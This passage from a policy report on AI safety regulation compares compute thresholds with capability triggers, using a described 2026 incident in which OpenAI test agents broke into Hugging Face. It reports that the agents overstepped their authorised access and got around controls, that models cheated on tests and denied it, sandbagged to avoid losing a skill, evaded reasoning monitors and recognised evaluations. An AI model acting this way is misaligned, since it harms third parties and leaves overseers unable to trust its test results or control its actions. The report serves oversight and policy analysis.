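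It is unclear whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Its shutdown requirement would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI could already stop its test runs and did so once it noticed the problem. Audits might have helped more, because an auditor could have noticed that OpenAI had not applied its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. But a yearly audit could easily have missed a test set up between visits.

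Compulsory audits would also have strengthened investigators' position after the incident. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine it, but limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They did useful work on what the agents did, but could not establish what OpenAI's managers knew in May.

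OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August the company asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Newsom had objected to SB 1047 partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security". He later signed SB 53, which used the same 10^26 compute threshold.

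### The case for a narrow law

SB 53's supporters wanted a law that would collect evidence without telling companies how to build models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, written after Newsom signed the bill, argues that there are no agreed standards yet for dangerous model behaviour, so the state should learn from disclosures before it imposes technical rules. It also warns that regular filings can become a formality and bury important information. The article accepts that a fixed compute threshold will become a less accurate measure of the capability it was meant to capture.

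This argument has some merit for incident reports. AI agents often cheat on tests in small ways, such as finding the answers on a public website. If developers had to report every case, the Office of Emergency Services would receive many reports and learn little from most of them. The lack of a reporting duty in July also did the public very little harm, since Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and OpenAI published its role two days after its alarm, well within the 15 days SB 53 allows.

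Other incidents of 2026 are better reasons for a wider duty. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website by autonomous agents in May. SB 53 did not cover that incident either, according to Mission Local. A duty to report near misses might have changed what happened at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report the agents' unauthorised internet access within 15 days of noticing it in late May, the state would have known by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. Having to write the report might have led OpenAI to investigate properly, whatever the state then did with it.

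A law could require reports of more than deaths and disasters without requiring reports of everything. It could add unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, which is a fairly clear event and much rarer than cheating on a test, so the extra reports would not overwhelm the office that reads them.

Not everyone who opposed SB 1047 has changed their mind. Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren told Mission Local that they did not regret urging Newsom to veto it. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training stage he blames for the incident. Such regulation would focus on how developers train a model, which total training compute does not measure.

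### Two reviews in November

On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order asking for recommendations on outside verification, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). He also told state agencies to speed up work on two new audit laws. One creates a voluntary scheme for approved auditors, and the other a register of people who audit AI systems. Neither law requires AI developers to undergo an audit.

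The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's summary of the recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and develop verified ways to contain and shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

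The governor's recommendations include no compute figure. If "all" is meant literally, training compute would no longer determine who has to meet the baseline standards. But the announcement also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so the state would still need a way to decide which models are powerful.

*Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November with contributors from GovAI and other institutions, takes a more gradual approach. It describes SB 53 as a critical first step and recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the design decisions that will shape the law's effects for years. Some contributors are not complete outsiders, since they have joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the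 Office of Emergency Services since working on the paper, which discloses these moves.

Both reviews call for better incident reporting, but they differ over who should decide what counts as safe. The Carnegie review supports letting companies design their own precautions while public bodies check the results, whereas the state's report would have the government set the minimum. The July attack somewhat supports the state's position, because OpenAI had effective monitoring available and chose not to use it on the tests that went wrong. The attack is a much weaker argument for covering all developers, since the company involved was one of the largest in the industry. The better argument for covering smaller developers is that efficiency gains are bringing dangerous capabilities within their reach.

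Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature widens the definition of a reportable incident but keeps the 10^26 threshold, developers still won't have to report attacks by models trained with less compute.

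## How capability-based triggers work

A capability-based trigger applies once tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, however little compute its developer used to train it. AI companies wrote the first of these triggers for themselves. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls such frameworks a foundation for the AI laws of California, New York and the EU.

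### From a harm to a duty

A developer or regulator can build a trigger in six steps. Suppose the worry is that someone will use a model to attack a power grid:

1. Name the harm, here a long blackout across a whole region.
2. Describe how a model could contribute. Attackers might lack the skill to find unknown flaws in the grid's software, and a model might find them instead.
3. State the ability that matters: finding and exploiting such flaws with little expert help.
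4. Choose tests for that ability, such as asking the model to break into copies of well-protected systems.
5. Decide what result counts as crossing the threshold.
6. Fix what the developer must then do, such as restricting access to the model or delaying its release.

The developer should decide what will follow from each result before it sees any of them, because a company that has just built a valuable model has a strong incentive to conclude that its existing safeguards are good enough.

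OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for abilities that meet five conditions. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to causing harm. The harm must be severe, not possible in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53 sets a far lower bar, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a disaster could count as catastrophic under state law and still be smaller than those OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent.

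Requiring a measurable ability also leaves gaps. OpenAI has no threshold for help with nuclear weapons, partly because outsiders can't study the subject without classified information. It also has no thresholds for working at length without human direction or for undermining safeguards, both of which it lists as areas for research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without direction and got around OpenAI's controls.

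### OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons

OpenAI has two levels in each area, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, the High level concerns terrorism by non-state groups using existing threats. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for these groups is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge needed to work out why an experiment failed. A model that supplied this knowledge would remove that obstacle.

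The framework therefore describes a High model as one that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Help is "counterfactual" only if it goes beyond what the person could have done with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI compared each model with the previous one instead of with a fixed baseline, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model seeming to make much difference.

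OpenAI runs four tests of laboratory troubleshooting for this level. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance, which OpenAI takes from the performance of human experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for the model that the company released in September 2026:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
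|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as correct answers because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal may hide knowledge that a determined user could extract. On the test of unwritten knowledge, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63.3 per cent. Counting 16 refusals as correct raises the total to 54, and the model exceeds the threshold only with this adjustment.

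Astra therefore passed three of the four tests. The framework has no rule for how many passes are enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, considers the scores with other evidence and may ask for deeper tests such as laboratory studies. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, but said further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. It is also considering retiring two of the three tests Astra passed, because models may have become too good at them for the scores to be informative.

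If a model is classified as High, OpenAI must protect it against theft. Before release, OpenAI must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. These can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users, and limiting some functions to people OpenAI trusts. The advisory group reviews a report on how well the safeguards work and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

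### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold would set the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity. In aviation, for example, regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

For a model, the extra risk from one kind of attack could be written as

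R = N × Δp × (1 − s)

where N is the number of people who attempt the attack each year, Δp is how much the model raises each person's chance of success, and s is the share of dangerous help that safeguards block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people a year try and that the model adds one percentage point to their chances. Without safeguards, the model would cause 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 extra attacks a year, or one every five years. If society will accept only one a century, the safeguards must block 95 per cent of the help:

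20 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.01

A capability threshold depends only on whether Δp is large enough to matter. The risk threshold is closer to what the public cares about, and a developer could use it to work out how good its safeguards have to be. But nobody has reliable figures for N, and laboratory studies can give only a rough idea of Δp. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help choose their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This is sensible as long as risk estimates remain so poor, but none of the leading frameworks gives a number for the underlying risk threshold.

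### Three companies' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) follow the same general steps as OpenAI's document but differ in what they cover and how firmly they bind each company.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
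| Levels | Two for weapons, one for each other domain | High and Critical in each domain | "Critical capability levels", with alert thresholds set below them |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows | The company's own planned safeguards; stricter ones are recommendations to the industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Stronger security, and a reviewed case for safety before release |

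Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI first reported a Critical model. A law that only required companies to follow their own frameworks would therefore impose different duties on two companies whose models had the same abilities.

The companies also find some abilities hard to define. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. If more compute and better methods normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

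9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July. Under the July version, a steady rate of progress doesn't count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration, but it concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

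Capability frameworks can cover improvements that compute thresholds miss. OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, including important agents used only inside the company and distilled models that turn out much more capable than expected. Developers can still use compute to help decide when to test. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of later improvements had accumulated. The current version requires Anthropic to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with extra analysis when a new model is significantly more capable.

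The most important difference is how much each company promises. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still required the company to have the specified safeguards in place before deploying a model that had passed a threshold. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't unconditionally promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research and it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

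Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. This worry is reasonable, and OpenAI's framework also lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. But both provisions weaken the trigger when competition is strongest and a company is most tempted to ignore it. A law that bound every developer would remove much of the reason for these provisions.

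### Acting before the danger is certain

Companies have mostly acted on these triggers without proof that a model had crossed a threshold, because they could not rule out a danger. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required evidence that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. If the evidence was too weak, the company had to apply stronger protections.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards on 22 May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It had not established that the model could do so. The safeguards included automated filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated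 insiders. It explained that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal the model. The explanation is plausible, but the timing shows how easily a company can change a requirement just before it has to meet it.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July, treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early alert threshold for the same group of weapons. OpenAI first classified a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

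In the same month, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Its staff were finding this capability harder to rule out, and the assessments had become "more subjective than we would like". The company published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. If the company had decided that the model was over the threshold, its policy would have required a fuller argument for safety.

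### Astra and the first Critical classification

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, as High in cybersecurity. The framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before any large-scale internal deployment of a model with that rating. But the attack came from a test, and OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of agents' reasoning to that test. The company had correctly identified the dangerous ability, but the framework's requirements for it did not clearly cover the test.

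A few weeks later, OpenAI faced the same question with Astra, a stronger model still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it could not rule out a Critical level in Astra. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general instruction.

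OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and while taking it Astra found and used two others that nobody had known about. Experts also had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It took control of the computer through the browser, and in the operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control. Two systems are fewer than "many", so OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise, and the findings justified its cautious reading.

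If a model reached the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The published framework therefore had no standard for Critical models when the company needed one.

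OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many tasks were still on hold on 18 August, including the largest planned reinforcement learning run. That run restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Whether this counts as a halt depends on whether the new rules were the missing Critical standard, and only OpenAI judged that.

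The trigger still led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development, encrypt saved copies of the model and at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, which took roughly a fifth as much computation as the activity being monitored. In a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the system card also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

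The effect of the threshold is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because of the attack, and many of the new controls addressed weaknesses it had exposed. A company that reached the same threshold without a recent public failure might have done less.

### Capability criteria in law

The EU has gone furthest in writing capability thresholds into its rules. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

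For each of these risks, the signatory normally defines "systemic risk tiers", measurable levels based mainly on a model's capabilities. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached, and the signatory must estimate when it expects to pass its current highest tier. The British lifeboat table had no such requirement. The signatory must also decide in advance what would make the risk acceptable, and may continue with the model only if the risk meets that standard.

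The companies write the tiers themselves, so two developers may set them in different places under the Code. The Code does require them to assign responsibility for the decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains that a company must separate four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. This could help with the problem in Astra's case, where the company both set the standard and decided whether it had met it, although the company's own staff may still fill all four roles.

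These tiers matter only for models that the Act already classes as posing systemic risk, usually those above 10^25 operations. When the Commission decides whether to designate a smaller model, Annex XIII of the Act tells it to consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how easily it learns new tasks and what tools it can use
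- the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Much of this list concerns size or popularity, and the entry on evaluations sets no minimum score. The Commission can therefore respond to abilities that nobody foresaw in 2024, but a developer with a strong model below the 10^25 threshold can't tell from the list whether the model will be designated.

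California relies on the companies' thresholds more directly, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. A company could therefore break a promise that appears only in its voluntary framework without necessarily breaking SB 53.

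The US government drew up its own framework for evaluating frontier capabilities in 2026 but did not publish it. The public can't tell which abilities it covers, what result counts as dangerous, or whether anyone must act on a dangerous result.

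## Whether capability-based triggers keep up

Better training methods do not weaken a rule based on a model's abilities, but measuring those abilities is much harder than counting the operations used to train it. The tests for dangerous abilities also go out of date, and the company that runs them usually decides what the results mean.

### Tests that wear out

When Epoch AI opened Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the test saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models. FrontierMath doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but it shows how soon a very hard test can stop being useful.

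A British test of hacking ability became outdated just as quickly. The government's AI Security Institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how one range replaced another. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in.

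GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a UK cybersecurity test. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, solved it in every completed run. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help, and the speed of progress surprised the institute that ran the test, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do, which may be more than the public can get from them.

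A test that goes from no successes to complete success between two models gives a regulator no warning. Partial scores give a little. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports how many of the 32 steps in an attack on a company network each model completed. With a fixed computing budget, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anyone following those scores could have seen the danger coming, but a model completed the whole attack just two months after the February result.

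Saturation does only limited harm to a capability trigger, because the trigger is an ability described in words and the test is only a way of detecting it. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws, so OpenAI wrote a new test without changing its definition of the Critical level. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations has no such definition apart from the number itself.

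Replacing a test that models already pass is harder in biology. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Engineers can build a new simulated network in months and score models on it automatically, while a laboratory study needs volunteers, equipment and enough time for the biological experiments to run.

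Many models can also end up at the same capability level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both cybersecurity and biology, including Luna, the cheapest. Both GPT-6.2 models are Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Covering many models is a fault in a compute threshold, which should pick out exceptional ones, but a capability level should cover more models if more have become dangerous.

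The top of the scale is a bigger concern, because OpenAI's 2025 framework has no level above Critical. A future model far better at hacking than Astra would have the same rating, as in the top row of the lifeboat table. OpenAI would still have to match its safeguards to the risk, but the framework sets no further point at which the company must stop and reassess.

### Results that come after the model exists

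Capability tests require a model that is at least partly trained. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, based on tests from the previous few days and a conclusion it had reached the night before. By then it already had a model that someone might want to steal.

Employees may also use a model before anyone has finished assessing it. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. Both risks can arise inside the company, so a trigger tied to public release would miss them. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test of models that OpenAI was running internally. OpenAI now requires an alignment check before it puts a model into internal use. This reduces how much a model runs before it is assessed but can't eliminate it,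 since the check itself involves running the model.

Another remedy is to set the alarm early. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer, so that a test would give warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous ability. The buffer was in effective compute. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, and a sixfold buffer lasts:

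ln 6 ÷ ln 13.8 ≈ 0.68 years, or about eight months

If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead, the buffer lasts less than six months. Either period would give a company useful time to strengthen its security. But Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer needed to be. It now relies on informal estimates of how further progress will affect its models, and their accuracy depends on the judgment of the people making them.

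### Scores that understate ability

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to bring out what it can do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

Repeated attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model has a chance p of succeeding at a task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

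1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time looks weak in a single trial, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Repeated attempts matter most in hacking, where an attacker can usually see which one worked. They matter less for making a pathogen, where each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work and a failure may be hard to recognise.

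The British institute's researchers measured a similar effect on their cyber ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, required no special skill from the person running the model, and showed no sign of levelling off. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompting and tool use. Most improved benchmark scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. One good technique discovered after a test could therefore use up all of Anthropic's old buffer.

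OpenAI tries to avoid underestimating its models by running capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound. That is the right approach, but the bound holds only for the methods OpenAI tried. Users may later find better ones, and a model that stays on sale for a year will be used with many of them.

Scores can also be too high, because a model that finds the answer key may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. The AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Evaluators therefore need to read test records as well as scores.

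### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators say a model shows "evaluation awareness" when it gives signs of having recognised a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one automated assessment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found the behaviour in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

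OpenAI's November 2026 findings do suggest a trend across its own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), records more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than before. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. These similar scores are harder to interpret if the model recognises the tests more often.

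Evidence suggests that models' test results change when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI accepts that this recognition has already influenced some alignment tests, and found that reasoning about being tested increased while it was training o3 and later models to be more capable. Bharadwaj summarises a study by the research company Goodfire and the AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

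Most of this evidence concerns how a model behaves, whereas most capability triggers depend on what it can do. A model can't fake success on a hacking test, but it could fail one on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and a document explaining that a high score would lead its developers to remove its skill at arithmetic. Its accuracy fell from 99 to 34 per cent. The researchers had made the incentive obvious, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often models do this in ordinary tests. The results on Zero Energy are somewhat reassuring, since a model hiding its hacking ability would be unlikely to solve the hardest test available.

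Triggers that depend on behaviour are more exposed to misleading test results. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI reasonably added a warning to the model's system card that the lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh the result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

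The two main ways developers can respond are to make tests more realistic, which Anthropic called urgent after the results for Sonnet 4.5, and to watch what models do outside tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of monitoring during training and internal work, along with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. But the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Compute thresholds have an advantage here because a model can't alter the number of operations its developer used to train it.

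### Who moves the threshold

A company can change its own capability thresholds whenever its leaders agree, while a legislature has to vote in public to change a threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten theirs repeatedly.

| Date | Change | Company's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Abilities do not come in neat levels | Mixed |
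| April 2025 | OpenAI added reports on its safeguards, and stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk | Other policies would deal with persuasion | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice to the industry, and began publishing regular risk reports | One company pausing alone might not make the world safer | Weaker promises, more disclosure |
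| May 2026 | Anthropic redefined its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapon | To follow the threat more closely | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Anthropic excluded steady progress from its threshold for automated research | The threshold should mark runaway acceleration | Probably looser |
| September 2026 | OpenAI required an alignment check before internal use | Internal use had become riskier | Stricter |

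Critics focused on the February rewrite. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite inside the company, thinks that making such specific commitments was a mistake. GovAI falls between the two. It would rather companies be honest about what they will do than make promises they won't keep, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

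Some of these revisions plainly adapt the rules to new research. Anthropic's old rules specified particular methods, such as how much compute to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, and the research made those methods obsolete. Keeping them would have repeated the error of the lifeboat table. The changes to the threshold for automated research are harder to judge. Anthropic revised the threshold's definition in April and July 2026, soon after admitting that the threshold was getting harder to rule out. Its reasons make sense, and readers had asked for the April clarification, but outsiders should still be suspicious of any threshold that changes as models approach it.

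An outsider could settle the matter only by knowing whether a current model would have crossed the threshold under the old wording. Anthropic publishes every version of its policy with a list of changes, so anyone can compare the wording, but the company holds most of the evidence about its models. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

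Anthropic must submit a risk report to outside experts if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, so the disputed definition also affects when outsiders review these reports. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, has been able to request such a review at any time. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the change.

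### What each kind of threshold caught

A proper comparison would list the training compute of every model that its developer rated as dangerous. Nobody outside the companies can make one, because developers publish the ratings but mostly keep the compute secret. The table instead uses Epoch AI's estimates and Sam McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's 2026 models.

| Model | Training compute | Capability finding | Caught by |
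|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Below 10^25 | None announced by its developer | Neither |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | About 4.6 × 10^26 | None announced by its developer | Compute |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 1.5 × 10^26, a speculative estimate | Anthropic could not rule out help with weapons | Probably both |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Unpublished | High in biology, as a precaution | Capability; probably not compute |
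| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26 | Protections for any model past the lower weapons threshold | Capability, for at least some |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, July 2026 | Unpublished | High in cybersecurity and biology | Capability; compute unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | Unpublished | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology | Capability; compute unknown |

Among models identified by name, ChatGPT Agent is the best example of one that a capability trigger caught and a 10^26 threshold would have missed. Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model earlier that year, was below 10^26, so the agent probably was too. The Claude models of 2026 are stronger evidence in one way, because the compute figure comes from an Anthropic co-founder. But some of them may have been small models that needed no special protection.

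Grok 3 is the clearest case of a model that a compute threshold would cover and a capability trigger might miss. No law with a 10^26 threshold was in force when xAI released it, but California's current rules would have covered it. xAI announced no dangerous ability in Grok 3. The model might have had none, or nobody might have looked hard enough, but a compute threshold would apply in either case.

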